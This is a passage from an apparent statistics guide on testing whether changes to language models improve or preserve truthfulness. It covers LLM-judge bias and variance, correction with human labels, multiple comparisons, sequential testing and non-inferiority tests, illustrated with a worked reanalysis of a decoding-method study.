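GPT-judge made a larger error of this kind. Lin and colleagues ran the biggest GPT-3 model with no prompt and with a prompt that made it answer as though writing a blog post. Human graders found 28.9% of the answers true without the prompt and 35.7% with it, a gap of 6.8 pp. GPT-judge gave 27.3% and 40.5%, a gap of 13.2 pp, nearly twice as large. If its published agreement rates apply to the same verdicts, it rated about 19% of the false blog-style answers as true, compared with about 8% of the false answers given without a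 prompt. Lin and colleagues note that it did poorly on long, multi-sentence answers, which were rare in its training data.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites evidence that language model graders also favor longer answers, confident answers and their own answers. Fine-tuning and new system prompts often change length and tone, so a developer should check the assumption that the grader treats two variants equally.

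### The choice of grader

When a developer uses a language model as the grader, the score depends on the choice of model and grading prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats these choices as part of what Messing calls total evaluation error. He first runs a small pilot that crosses several graders, grading prompts, temperatures and repeats. He then uses a statistical model to divide the variance of the score among these sources and predict the standard error of other designs.

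One of his examples uses 141 answers from four language models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three graders decided whether each answer was safe. Differences in the graders' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements over particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the grading prompt accounted for less than 0.5% by itself, but differences in how graders responded to the wordings added 12.4%. In this example and one on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected intervals are about two to three times as wide as the ordinary ones.

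The effect of using a single grader, like that of a shared prompt template, doesn't shrink as the test grows. Messing showed this with 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Three graders scored each match under five prompts. He built ordinary 95% intervals from one grader and one prompt, then checked how often they contained the average over all 15 combinations. Coverage was reasonable with 100 matches but fell to 78% with 2,000, because the intervals had narrowed around one grader's scores. The corrected intervals contained the average at least 95% of the time.

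Messing's figures don't transfer directly to a comparison of two variants. A strict grader lowers both variants' scores, so much of the effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Any tendency to grade one variant more strictly remains, and Messing says that his breakdown doesn't yet capture this interaction. His framework also measures whether graders agree, not whether they are right, so three graders who all believed the same myth would look perfectly reliable.

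### Nine graders, about two votes

Shared mistakes are common. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 sentence pairs and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The effective number of independent votes is the number of graders divided by the design effect from the previous section, with this correlation as r. For nine graders it is 2.2, and adding more graders with the same average correlation couldn't raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

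If the nine graders had erred independently, a majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single grader at 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. When they all agreed, which happened on 319 items, they were wrong 9% of the time, so unanimity is much weaker evidence than it looks. Different prompts and temperatures barely changed the effective number of votes, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it slightly. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent graders. The one exception was an unstable method that did better on one dataset but worse than a simple majority on another.

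The comparison with the best grader is a little unfair to the panel, since nobody can identify the best grader without correct labels. The average grader was right only 67.5% of the time, so the panel protected against choosing a poor one. Kohli also chose many items on which people disagree, and none of the tasks was a truthfulness test. But the deficit persisted on a test of which of two answers is better, where the panel reached 92.7% accuracy but had only 2.0 effective votes. Errors might be at least as correlated on TruthfulQA if the graders learned the same misconceptions, though a reference answer should help.

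### Why regrading shows so little noise

Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about how much grading matters in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*. Their Microsoft test has 120 expert questions about office documents and checks the answers against 5,414 separate claims. They collected three sets of answers from each of three chatbots, and a panel of three language models graded every set three times. The standard deviation was 0.25 to 0.45 pp between sets of answers, but only 0.15 to 0.18 pp between gradings of the same answers. They concluded that collecting more answers is a better use of money than repeating the grading.

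This is compatible with Messing's results because the two studies varied different things. Shaik and colleagues repeated the grading with the same three models, and Messing also found that repeating a grader adds very little variance, less than 0.5% of the total in his safety example. Most of his variance came from changing the grader. His safety analysis also held the answers fixed, so it did not measure variation between answers from the same model.

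One of the graders in the Microsoft test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, applied stricter criteria than the other two. Dropping any one grader left the verdict unchanged on only 78% to 89% of the claims. A different panel could therefore shift the scores by far more than 0.15 pp, and the reported confidence intervals don't include that uncertainty. The low noise shows that the panel is consistent, which is enough for ranking chatbots under that panel's standard, but not that the standard is correct or treats every chatbot equally.

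### Correcting the estimate with human labels

The most direct remedy is to have people grade some of the answers and use their verdicts to correct the rest. Arawjo recommends a method called prediction-powered inference, which his free Python package evalstats implements. For two variants that answered the same questions, it works like this:

1. Finish adjusting the grader on other data. Even informal changes to its prompt, made after looking at the labeled answers, would make its errors seem smaller than they are.
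2. Choose questions completely at random and have people grade both variants' answers to each one.
3. Calculate the change in score on all the questions according to the grader.
4. On the labeled questions, calculate the change according to the people and subtract the change according to the grader.
5. Add the result of step 4 to the result of step 3.

The grader might measure a gain of 4.0 pp on the whole test. On the questions that people also labeled, it might measure 4.4 pp while the human labels give 2.6 pp. The corrected gain would then be 4.0 + (2.6 − 4.4) = 2.2 pp. The method works even if nobody knows why the grader errs. Arawjo's version also gives the grader's scores a weight between 0 and 1, so a poor grader has little influence on the estimate.

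He illustrates the correction with artificial data, in which a grader that favors long text scores two versions of a writing assistant on 60 items. The second version is truly better by 1.5 points out of 25, but it writes more briefly, so the grader scores it 0.08 points lower. Correcting the scores with human labels for 15 items per version gives an estimated gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The grader agreed closely with the human labels (0.83, where 1 is perfect), so a developer who checked only agreement would have trusted the wrong result.

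Arawjo recommends that researchers apply the correction however high the agreement is. In his simulations of true-or-false grading, a biased grader with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (agreement beyond chance, on a scale up to 1) still produced false positives about 37% of the time. On rating scales, the false-positive rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This happens because when a grader has little random noise, even a small consistent bias looks statistically significant.

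Perfect agreement on a small sample doesn't guarantee that a grader is accurate either. By the rule of three, a grader that makes no mistakes on 30 answers could still have an error rate of up to 10%. The correction would treat such a grader as perfect, so Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labeled items per variant, one false positive and one false negative.

### How many human labels

Arawjo requires at least 15 human labels per variant, below which evalstats reports no corrected results, and recommends at least 30. These minimums keep the method well behaved but don't give it enough power to detect a small change.

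The value of the labels depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the grader's results and the human ones. For a paired comparison, these results are the question-by-question differences. With N questions in total and L labeled ones, the corrected estimate is about as precise as human labels on

L / ( 1 − ρ² (1 − L/N) )

questions. Arawjo considers a grader worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4, which makes the labels go about 1.5 times as far on a large test. Below 0.2, he would discard the grader's scores and analyze the human labels alone.

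The grader with Se = 0.95 and Sp = 0.90 is right on 93% of answers when 60% are true. If its mistakes on the two variants are independent, ρ² for the differences is about 0.57. On a 4,326-question test the size of SimpleQA, 30 labeled questions would then give an MDE of 16 pp. Detecting a difference of 3 pp would take about 1,240 labeled questions, compared with 2,100 if people did all the grading. If the grader gave both variants the same verdict whenever both were right or both were wrong, about 560 labeled questions would be enough.

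Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when a grader is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. A larger reduction requires a stronger grader, which is hard to find for a developer testing one of the leading models.

A small human-labeled sample has very little power to check whether the grader is fair, so passing that check doesn't justify relying on the uncorrected scores. Detecting that a grader accepts 10% of one variant's false answers and 13% of the other's takes about 1,800 false answers from each variant. If 40% of answers are false, that requires labeling more than 4,000 answers per variant. The correction doesn't need to establish that the grader is fair, because its interval includes the uncertainty about the bias.

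Developers who can't afford enough labels to detect a 3 pp change can still learn what the grader gets wrong by having people grade every discordant question, which costs about a quarter as much as grading the whole test. It is better to base the corrected estimate on a random sample, because the correction requires random sampling and grading only discordant questions misses those where the grader wrongly gave both variants the same verdict.

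### Tests with fewer than 100 questions

Arawjo also used simulations to compare statistical methods for tests with 15 to 100 questions. He recommends the Wilson interval for a single true-or-false score and the Bonett–Price interval for the difference between two variants on the same questions. The Bonett–Price method counts the questions that only the first variant got right and those that only the second got right, then adds one to each count before applying the usual formula. If the new variant does better on 12 of 60 questions and worse on 5, the interval runs from −2 to 25 pp. In his simulations, the Bonett–Price method had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives than the Bayesian paired method of Bowyer and colleagues, and was much faster to compute.

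He strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 questions. For paired true-or-false results, none of the bootstrap methods he tried reached 95% coverage even at 100 questions. For p-values, he recommends mid-p, a variant of McNemar's test that is less conservative than the exact version. When the package corrects for grading errors, it replaces the mid-p test with a corrected paired t-test and requires at least 50 graded questions.

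Arawjo tried these methods on eight prompts for sorting support tickets, a real task with known answers for 120 tickets. Picking the prompt with the highest score on 20 random tickets would have meant choosing an inferior one 43% of the time. The recommended intervals ruled out even the worst prompt in only 3% of draws of 20 tickets, but in 97% of draws of 80.

### Several graders and blind grading

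Using more than one grader helps most when human labels are scarce. In Messing's safety example, three graders with three grading prompts cut the standard error by 49% compared with one grader and one prompt, at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and eight repeats reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. On Chatbot Arena, averaging over graders and prompts also raised agreement with the human votes, by 5.5 percentage points when graders rated each answer on a scale and by 1.3 points when they chose between two answers.

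Kohli's results suggest using only a few graders, since the first five of his nine provided 90% of the panel's independent information. Human labels can also show whether one grader is clearly better than the rest, in which case adding weaker graders may reduce accuracy. Reporting the change separately for each grader takes little extra work and shows whether the result depends on the grader. If the change is a gain of 4 pp with one grader and a loss of 1 pp with another on the same answers, averaging the two would hide the disagreement.

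All graders should work blind. For human graders, this means removing the variants' names and mixing their answers in random order, so that nobody can favor the new version and a grader who becomes stricter partway through penalizes both variants about equally. If a language model does the grading, the same model version and prompt should be used for both variants. Comparing a new score with one from last year's grader risks mistaking a change in the grader for a change in truthfulness. Blinding doesn't hide an answer's length or tone, so a grader that prefers long answers will still favor them, and the estimate will still need correcting.

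## Checking whether a reported improvement is real

Readers usually learn of a gain in truthfulness from two scores and perhaps a p-value. Judging whether the gain is real takes a few more facts. It helps to check them in this order, because a problem at an early step can make the later calculations pointless:

1. Find out what the researchers compared, including the score, the baseline, the grader, the number of questions, and any overlap between the test and the training data.
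2. Recalculate the change and its standard error from the questions on which the two variants disagreed.
3. Work out how large a gain had to be to reach significance on that test, since a small test can only produce significant results that are large.
4. Count the other comparisons the researchers made, the variants they tried and dropped, and the times they looked at the results before stopping.

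*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, which the independent researcher Ao Sun released in June 2026, is a good study to practice on because it gives enough detail for most of these checks and some of its conclusions fail them.

### A retest of 15 methods

Decoding-time methods change how a model chooses its words without retraining it. Earlier papers reported that such methods raised TruthfulQA scores by 10 to 30 percentage points, but mostly for models that started at 25% to 33%. Sun asked whether the methods still help models trained to follow instructions, which start at 61% to 76%. Sun tested five Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, all much less capable than today's leading models. Besides TruthfulQA, the tests included 500 questions each from HaluEval QA and TriviaQA, which also measure factual accuracy.

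The 15 methods fall into four groups:

- Simple settings, such as a different temperature.
- Published methods that Sun reimplemented. DoLA compares the predictions of a model's early and late layers, inference-time intervention shifts the model's internal activations in a direction associated with truth, and contrastive decoding subtracts the predictions of a weaker model.
- Small trained add-ons, including TRACE-LD, which has 2.3 million parameters and adjusts the probability of each word.
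- Prompting methods. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons before it answers. In self-critique, it answers, criticizes its answer and revises it.

The baseline is greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word. The main score is the share of answers that are both true and informative. Sun first compared the methods on 100 TruthfulQA questions, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and then ran three of them on all 817:

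| Method | Change, 100 questions | Change, 817 questions | 95% interval, 817 questions | Wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | +2.0 pp | +1.0 pp | −1.6 to +3.5 pp | 61 / 53 |
| TRACE-LD | +1.0 pp | −2.0 pp | −4.9 to +1.1 pp | 72 / 88 |
| Self-critique | +12.0 pp | +3.1 pp | +0.5 to +5.6 pp | 68 / 43 |

A win is a question that only the method got right, and a loss is one that only greedy decoding got right.

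### Training data, graders and baselines

Sun lists five things that can change the conclusion about a method: overlap between training and test data, the choice of grader, missing baselines, changes in answer length or the number of refusals, and statistical noise.

TRACE-LD appeared to gain 7.5 pp when its training data included 27% of the TruthfulQA questions, but only 1.0 pp when Sun trained it on HaluEval instead. This suggests that the overlap inflated the score. In a follow-up experiment in the same study, however, the score fell by 1.5 pp with the same 27% overlap, and Sun concludes that more overlap hurts. The follow-up can't support that conclusion. Its scores are all multiples of 0.5 pp, which suggests that it used 200 questions. With 200 questions, the standard error for TRACE-LD is about 3.1 pp, so changes between −1.5 and +1.5 pp are indistinguishable from zero. Readers should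 still disregard any gain on questions that a method trained on, but the study doesn't establish how much the overlap inflated the score.

The choice of grader made an even larger difference. When a Llama model with 70 billion parameters graded the answers, TRACE-LD scored 1 pp above greedy decoding with one grading prompt and 3 pp below it with another. When a Qwen model graded them, TRACE-LD scored 21 pp below. A loss of 21 questions in 100 would be significant even if the two variants' grades had differed on every question, so chance is unlikely to explain the last result. At least one grader must make errors that favor one variant, and only human labels could show which result is right.

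Comparing a new method with a simple alternative takes little effort. Raising the temperature from 0, the greedy baseline, to 0.3 gained 2.0 percentage points on 100 questions, twice as much as TRACE-LD, without any training. The choice of score also matters. Contrastive decoding mostly made the model more cautious. It raised the share of true answers from 66% to 93%, but the share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 59% to 57%.

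Sun also compared answers of similar length, which cut TRACE-LD's gain from 1.0 to 0.5 percentage points, and excluded refusals, which turned the gain into a loss of 2.2 points. Both checks are sensible, but changes this small on 100 questions or fewer could easily be due to chance.

The retest doesn't show that the earlier papers were wrong. DoLA reported a gain of 12 pp on an older model that began at about 25%, and Sun's reimplementation scored below greedy decoding in all seven configurations on a model that began at about 61%. Both results could be right, because the newer model may already have learned whatever DoLA adds.

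### Recalculating from wins and losses

Wins and losses are the two kinds of discordant question in McNemar's test, so a reader can redo the test by hand. TRACE-LD has 72 wins and 88 losses. If the variants were equally good, the gap between these counts would have a standard deviation of about √160 = 12.6. The measured gap of 16 is about 1.3 standard deviations from zero (z ≈ 1.3), which gives a p-value of about 0.21, close to the 0.225 that Sun reports.

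The standard error of the change is √160 / 817, or 1.5 pp, so TRACE-LD could plausibly have lowered the score by almost 5 pp or raised it by 1 pp. The full test doesn't show that it does harm. The gain of 1.0 pp on 100 questions, which Sun says the full test reversed, would have a standard error of about 4.4 pp. It is therefore weak evidence of an improvement, and is compatible with a true change of −2.0 pp.

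For self-critique, wins and losses differ by 25 across 111 discordant questions, so z is 25 / √111 = 2.4, which agrees with the reported p-value of 0.021. The counts can also reveal arithmetic errors, because the difference between wins and losses, divided by the total number of questions, must equal the reported change. It does in all three rows.

### Significant but below the minimum detectable effect

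Sun reports a minimum detectable effect of 4.8 pp for the full test, yet self-critique reached significance with a difference of 3.1 pp. These results don't contradict each other, for two reasons.

First, the standard error differs between methods. An MDE of 4.8 pp implies a standard error of 1.7 pp, which is the standard error of a single score of 61% on 817 questions. That is a reasonable guess for a paired comparison before the results are known. But self-critique and greedy decoding disagreed on only 14% of the questions, so the standard error of their difference is 1.3 pp and the MDE is 3.6 pp. TRACE-LD disagreed with greedy decoding on 20% of the questions, so its MDE is 4.3 pp.

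The other reason is that a measured gain is significant at 1.96 standard errors, or 2.5 pp for self-critique, while the MDE is 2.8 standard errors, or 3.6 pp. A measured gain between 2.5 and 3.6 pp is therefore significant but smaller than the MDE.

Elsewhere in the study, Sun reports 4.8 pp for a test of 200 questions. This seems to be a mistake, since the same calculation gives 9.7 pp.

### Why overlapping intervals don't settle a comparison

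Many papers give a 95% interval for each score but not for the difference between scores, and readers often conclude that two scores don't differ if their intervals overlap. Readers who applied that rule to the self-critique result would have missed the improvement. The interval for greedy decoding runs from 57.8% to 64.4%, and the usual formula gives 60.8% to 67.4% for self-critique. These intervals overlap for more than half their length, but the interval for the difference excludes zero.

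The rule fails because it adds the two margins of error together. When the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the margin for the difference is smaller than the sum. It is usually smaller still when both variants answered the same questions. If two scores have equal standard errors and independent errors, their intervals stop overlapping only when the difference reaches 2.8 times its standard error, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the difference has to reach 3.9 times its standard error, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0001.

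Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, provide a less clear-cut example. They had four open-weight models answer 500 TruthfulQA questions twice. In one condition, the models saw nothing new before the second answer. In another, they saw the views of six simulated people, three of whom gave the correct answer and three the same wrong one. An automatic truth score averaged 0.802 (interval 0.777 to 0.827) without the other views and 0.826 (interval 0.803 to 0.848) with them.

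A reader can recover each standard error by dividing the width of its interval by 3.92 (twice 1.96), which gives 0.0128 and 0.0115. Treating the scores as independent,

standard error of the difference = √( 0.0128² + 0.0115² ) ≈ 0.017,

and z is 0.024 / 0.017 = 1.4, which is not significant. But the questions were the same in both conditions, so the calculation should subtract the shared variation:

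standard error of the difference = √( 0.0128² + 0.0115² − 2ρ × 0.0128 × 0.0115 ).

With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.012 and z is about 2.0, which is borderline significant. At a correlation of 0.3, z would be 1.7, and at 0.7 it would be 2.5. We therefore can't tell from the published intervals whether the difference is significant. Guerra and colleagues could find out by resampling the questions and calculating the difference each time.

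Their study also includes a difference that is significant even without pairing, although the two intervals overlap. Another classifier estimated how strongly each answer supported the simulated people's wrong claim. The average rose from 14.2% (interval 12.1% to 16.2%) to 17.5% (15.3% to 19.6%), which gives a z of 2.2. So the mixed views seem to have made the models more truthful by one measure but more likely to accept a particular falsehood by the other.

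If two ordinary 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant, because the standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors.

### Exaggerated gains on small tests

Suppose that self-critique truly improves the score by 3.06 pp, the gain measured on the full test, and that it disagrees with greedy decoding on 14% of questions. On a test of 100 questions, the standard error would be 3.7 pp, so a measured gain would need to be about 7.2 pp to reach significance. If a developer used this smaller test and published only significant results, any gain they published would be at least about 2.4 times the true gain.

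The same assumptions give these results for other test sizes:

| Questions | Smallest significant gain | Power | Average size of a significant result | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.2 pp | 13% | 9.0 pp | 2.9 times |
| 200 | 5.1 pp | 22% | 6.6 pp | 2.1 times |
| 817 | 2.5 pp | 66% | 3.8 pp | 1.2 times |
| 1,130 | 2.1 pp | 80% | 3.4 pp | 1.1 times |

The average over all possible results, significant or not, would still be 3.1 pp at every size. The exaggeration comes from ignoring the results that are not significant.

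Gelman and Carlin (2014) named two errors of this kind in *Beyond Power Calculations*. A Type M (magnitude) error is the factor by which a significant result overstates the true effect, as in the last column. A Type S (sign) error is a significant result in the wrong direction. On 100 questions, about 2% of the significant results for self-critique would show a loss. Gelman and Carlin recommend calculating the Type M error and the Type S error rate after a study as well as before it, using an estimate of the true effect from outside the study.

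A small, noisy test produces large estimates whether the true effect is large or small, so a statistically significant gain is probably inflated. Readers can easily conclude instead that an effect must be especially strong if it reached significance against the odds. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* describes this as a known fallacy.

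Neuroscience provides the best-known evidence that this happens on a large scale. *Power failure*, by Button, Ioannidis and colleagues, found a median power of 21% across 49 meta-analyses and warned that published effects were therefore too large and hard to reproduce. At that power, the average significant result is 2.2 times the true effect. *Power-up*, by Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017), reanalyzed the same 730 studies and found that power varied so much between subfields that a single median was misleading. Studies linking single genes to traits had especially low power. Power also varies between truthfulness comparisons. A test of 817 questions has ample power to detect a gain of 10 percentage points but very little to detect a gain of 1, so the likely exaggeration depends on the comparison.

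Statisticians disagree about how useful these calculations are. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised to learn that Gelman doesn't use the method in practice and values it mainly as a rhetorical device. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the two statistics don't help researchers design or interpret studies. It recommends testing whether an effect exceeds a minimum that matters, while controlling the false-positive rate. For self-critique, such a test would be more informative than an exaggeration factor. If the minimum is 2 pp, the measured gain is less than one standard error above it, so the study doesn't show that the gain is large enough to matter. The exaggeration table is still a good warning against taking a significant result on 100 questions at face value.

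### A gap that chance doesn't explain

Exaggeration doesn't fully account for the drop from 12.0 to 3.1 pp. In a separate experiment on 200 questions, Sun measured a gain of 12.5 pp for self-critique, whereas a typical significant result at that sample size would be about 6.6 pp. That gain amounts to 25 questions, the same as the net gain on all 817. If the 200 questions were part of the 817 and the procedure was the same, self-critique produced no net gain on the other 617.

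A random sample of 200 would very rarely differ from the rest by this much, about four standard errors. Either the small samples weren't random or something changed between the runs, such as the prompt or the grader. Sun treats the difference as ordinary shrinkage.

This also casts doubt on one of the study's main recommendations, chain-of-thought prompting, which Sun considers the most robust of the methods and credits with a gain of 12.0 pp on TruthfulQA. That figure matches the result on 200 questions, where self-critique did equally well, and the full-test results don't include chain-of-thought. If its gain shrinks as much as self-critique's did, only about 3 pp will remain. The evidence from the other two tests is better. With the same model, chain-of-thought gained 19.4 pp on 500 HaluEval QA questions and 5.6 pp on 500 TriviaQA questions.

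### Comparing past gains with a test's resolution

Language researchers made similar mistakes before chatbots became common. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* compared typical improvements on each GLUE test, taken from papers published up to 2020, with that test's MDE. On MRPC, which has 1,725 sentence pairs, the average claimed improvement was 0.6 pp and the estimated MDE was 1.6 pp. On WNLI, with only 147 examples, the average improvement was 1.7 pp and the MDE was 5.3 pp. On the largest test, with 390,965 examples, the average improvement of 0.4 pp was well above the MDE of 0.1 pp.

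Most of these papers reported no significance test on the test set, so Card and colleagues estimated what such a test would have shown. They predicted that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power. They suggested adding examples to the smallest tests or retiring them. Researchers have long since moved on to other models and tests, but comparing typical gains with a test's MDE is still a good way to judge a new claim. If earlier methods typically gained 1 to 3 pp on a test with an MDE of 4 pp, a reported gain of 8 pp from a similar method probably overstates the true improvement.

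### Several comparisons at once

Sun compared three methods with greedy decoding on the full test. If none of the methods made a difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. For 15 methods it would be 54%. The true figures are somewhat lower because all the methods share a baseline, but still well above 5%.

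The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the false-positive rate by the number of comparisons. With three comparisons, a p-value has to be below 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167. Self-critique's p-value of 0.021, the study's only one below 0.05 on the full test, doesn't meet this threshold.

Two refinements are less strict when several comparisons show an effect:

- The Holm method starts with the smallest of m p-values and compares it with 0.05 / m, the next with 0.05 / (m − 1), and so on until one fails. It limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, as Bonferroni does, but never finds fewer differences.
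- The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / m, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05 / m, and so on. It finds the largest p-value that passes and accepts that one and all smaller ones. Instead of preventing every false positive, it keeps their expected share among the reported differences to 5%. This suits a developer who is screening many changes and will retest the promising ones.

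Self-critique is not significant under either correction, because its p-value still has to be below 0.0167. The result would have needed no correction if Sun had named self-critique in advance as the only method under test. Researchers should decide which comparisons to correct together before they see the results, since they can otherwise drop comparisons until the result they want becomes significant.

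### The best of many variants

A researcher who picks the highest-scoring variant has compared all of them, even without calculating a p-value for the others. Suppose 15 variants are all as truthful as the baseline, with scores near 60% and a correlation of 0.5 between any two scores. On average, the highest-scoring variant will score 6.0 pp above the baseline on 100 questions and 2.1 pp above it on 817 questions.

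Sun reports the best of seven configurations for DoLA and the best of three strengths for inference-time intervention. This selection favors the methods, so it strengthens the conclusion that they didn't help. The same practice would be misleading in a paper that claimed an improvement, especially if the paper didn't mention the other configurations.

The best protection is to choose the variant on one set of questions and measure its gain on another. The measured gain is then unbiased, however many variants the developer tried, and an ordinary significance test applies. Testing the winner on a larger set that includes the original questions removes only part of the bias, because the lucky results on those questions still count toward the score. If the questions in Sun's smaller experiments were part of the full 817, the full test was not an independent confirmation of self-critique.

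### How many leaderboard gaps hold up

A leaderboard of 10 models allows 45 of these comparisons. Kotawala measured how many of the gaps on two public leaderboards were large enough for their tests to detect. The tasks cover school science, common sense, mathematics and professional knowledge, not truthfulness, so the proportions may differ on truthfulness tests, but the calculation would be the same.

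A gap can be called resolved if the test has enough questions to detect a true gap of that size with 80% power. This requires a z of at least 2.8, which is stricter than the usual threshold for statistical significance. For example, the eighth and ninth models on MMLU-Pro were 0.9 pp apart, with a p-value of about 0.007. The gap was significant but unresolved, because z was 2.7.

The first leaderboard provided 40 comparisons, from five open-weight models on four tasks, and 11 were unresolved. Every gap up to 2 percentage points was unresolved, and every gap above 5 points was resolved. With a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons, z must exceed 3.2 for significance, which raises the required number of questions by a factor of 2.1 and leaves 14 comparisons unresolved.

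On MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between neighboring models in the top 10 were unresolved despite the test's 12,032 questions. Correcting for nine comparisons didn't change the count, but allowing for clusters of questions in the same subject raised it to six. One of the two additional gaps was 6.6 pp. Detecting it would require 433 questions if they were independent, but 13,621 with clustering, because the stronger model's lead came mostly from a few subjects. As with TruthfulQA's categories, a claim limited to the test's 14 subjects in their present proportions doesn't need the clustering correction.

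### Repeated looks at the results

If a developer runs a test in batches and stops as soon as the difference is significant, each check of the results adds another chance of a false positive. A threshold of z = 1.96 gives a false-positive rate of 5% for a single check, but the overall rate rises to about 14% with five equally spaced checks and about 19% with ten. A developer who plans five checks in advance can keep the overall rate at 5% by requiring a z of 2.41 at each one.

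Leaderboards have no planned end, since new models keep arriving. For this situation, Kotawala uses a test that stays valid however often anyone looks. It works like a bet against the claim that the two models are equally good:

1. Take the discordant questions in the order in which they arrive, and treat each as a coin toss that one model or the other wins.
2. Calculate the probability of the results so far for many different biased coins, and average these probabilities.
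3. Divide the average by the probability of the same results for a fair coin.
4. Report a difference if this ratio ever reaches 20.

If the models are equally good, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, even if the test continues forever. In Kotawala's simulations, a test with this guarantee needed 1.8 to 2.3 times as many questions on average as an ordinary fixed-size test. Under this standard, 14 of the 40 comparisons on the first leaderboard were unresolved, as were 5 of the 9 on MMLU-Pro.

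If every coin gets equal weight, the ratio for self-critique's 68 wins and 43 losses is only about 2. That result would be far from convincing if Sun had been free to stop testing at any point. A developer who can fix the number of questions in advance should do so and check the results only once.

### Power calculated from the observed effect

After a disappointing result, researchers sometimes calculate the power their test would have had if the true effect equaled the measured one. For TRACE-LD, this "observed power" is 24%. A researcher might then argue that the method could well work and the test was too weak to show it.

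In *The Abuse of Power* (2001), the statisticians Hoenig and Heisey rejected the use of observed power, which is calculated by assuming that the true effect equals the measured one. Observed power depends only on the p-value, so it adds no information. A result exactly at the 5% threshold always has an observed power of about 50%, and every nonsignificant result has less. Among nonsignificant results, higher observed power means a smaller p-value, which is stronger evidence that an effect exists. Some researchers conclude the opposite, taking a nonsignificant result with fairly high observed power as good evidence that there is no effect. Card and colleagues also warn against calculating power from the outcome of a single experiment.

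Kotawala's resolution measure seems open to the same objection, because it also starts from the measured gap. He divides the actual number of questions by the number needed to detect a gap of that size. He replies that he uses the ratio only to judge whether the test is large enough for gaps like the one measured, not to argue that a ranking is true or false. He acknowledges that for a single pair the ratio adds no information to the p-value. The ratio equals (z / 2.8)², which is 0.7 for self-critique and 0.2 for TRACE-LD.

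This answers the objection that the measure misuses power, but the measure is still unreliable for planning a follow-up because it depends on the measured gain. At the measured gain of 3.1 pp, a test of self-critique would need about 1,130 questions for 80% power. If chance has exaggerated the gain and the true gain is 2 pp, the test would need about 2,700. A developer deciding whether to use self-critique should therefore plan the follow-up around the smallest gain that would justify generating each answer twice.

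## Showing that a model has not become less truthful

Developers often change a model for reasons unrelated to truthfulness, such as making it cheaper to run or better at a specialized task, and then want to claim that its answers are as true as before. But such changes can make the model less truthful. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that fine-tuning often makes models invent answers to questions beyond their knowledge. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning of a small Qwen model lowered its TruthfulQA score by 13.9 percentage points.

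The usual evidence that a change did no harm is a comparison that finds no significant difference, but a test with too few questions can also produce that result when there is a real loss. At the usual paired variance, a comparison on 817 questions misses a true loss of 3 pp more than half the time, and one on 100 questions misses it about 91% of the time. Treating "no significant change" as proof of safety therefore gives developers an incentive to use less sensitive tests.

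Without a stated standard, researchers can also describe similar results in opposite ways. The fine-tuning study presents its own method, which lost 2.6 pp on TruthfulQA, as a way to preserve truthfulness. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) says that a standard training method degraded a model whose multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA fell by 2.8 pp. If both used about 817 questions with the usual variance, each change has a standard error of about 1.7 pp. The loss of 2.6 pp is then compatible with anything from a true loss of 6 pp to a small gain. (The 11.3 pp advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is far too large to blame on the choice of questions.)

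### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Let d be the true change in the truthfulness score, new version minus old, and let M be the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that the developer declares acceptable before testing. The test starts by assuming that the loss is unacceptable:

- null hypothesis: d ≤ −M
- alternative hypothesis: d > −M

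The developer can claim non-inferiority if the lower end of the 95% interval for the change is above −M. When the true loss is exactly M, this happens 2.5% of the time, which is the test's one-sided false-positive rate. A small test now makes the developer's claim harder to establish, because its wide interval will usually extend below −M.

An equivalence test also limits how large the gain can be. Its null hypothesis is that d is either at or below −M or at or above +M, so the developer has to show that the whole confidence interval lies between −M and +M. A non-inferiority test is usually enough for truthfulness, because an improvement is not a problem. An equivalence test suits a claim that an update left the model's behavior unchanged.

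Regulators use the 95% interval for both tests, and *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) applies the same rule to comparisons of AI methods. Many researchers instead use a 90% interval for equivalence, which amounts to two one-sided tests at 5% each. The narrower interval makes the test easier to pass, so researchers should report which one they used.

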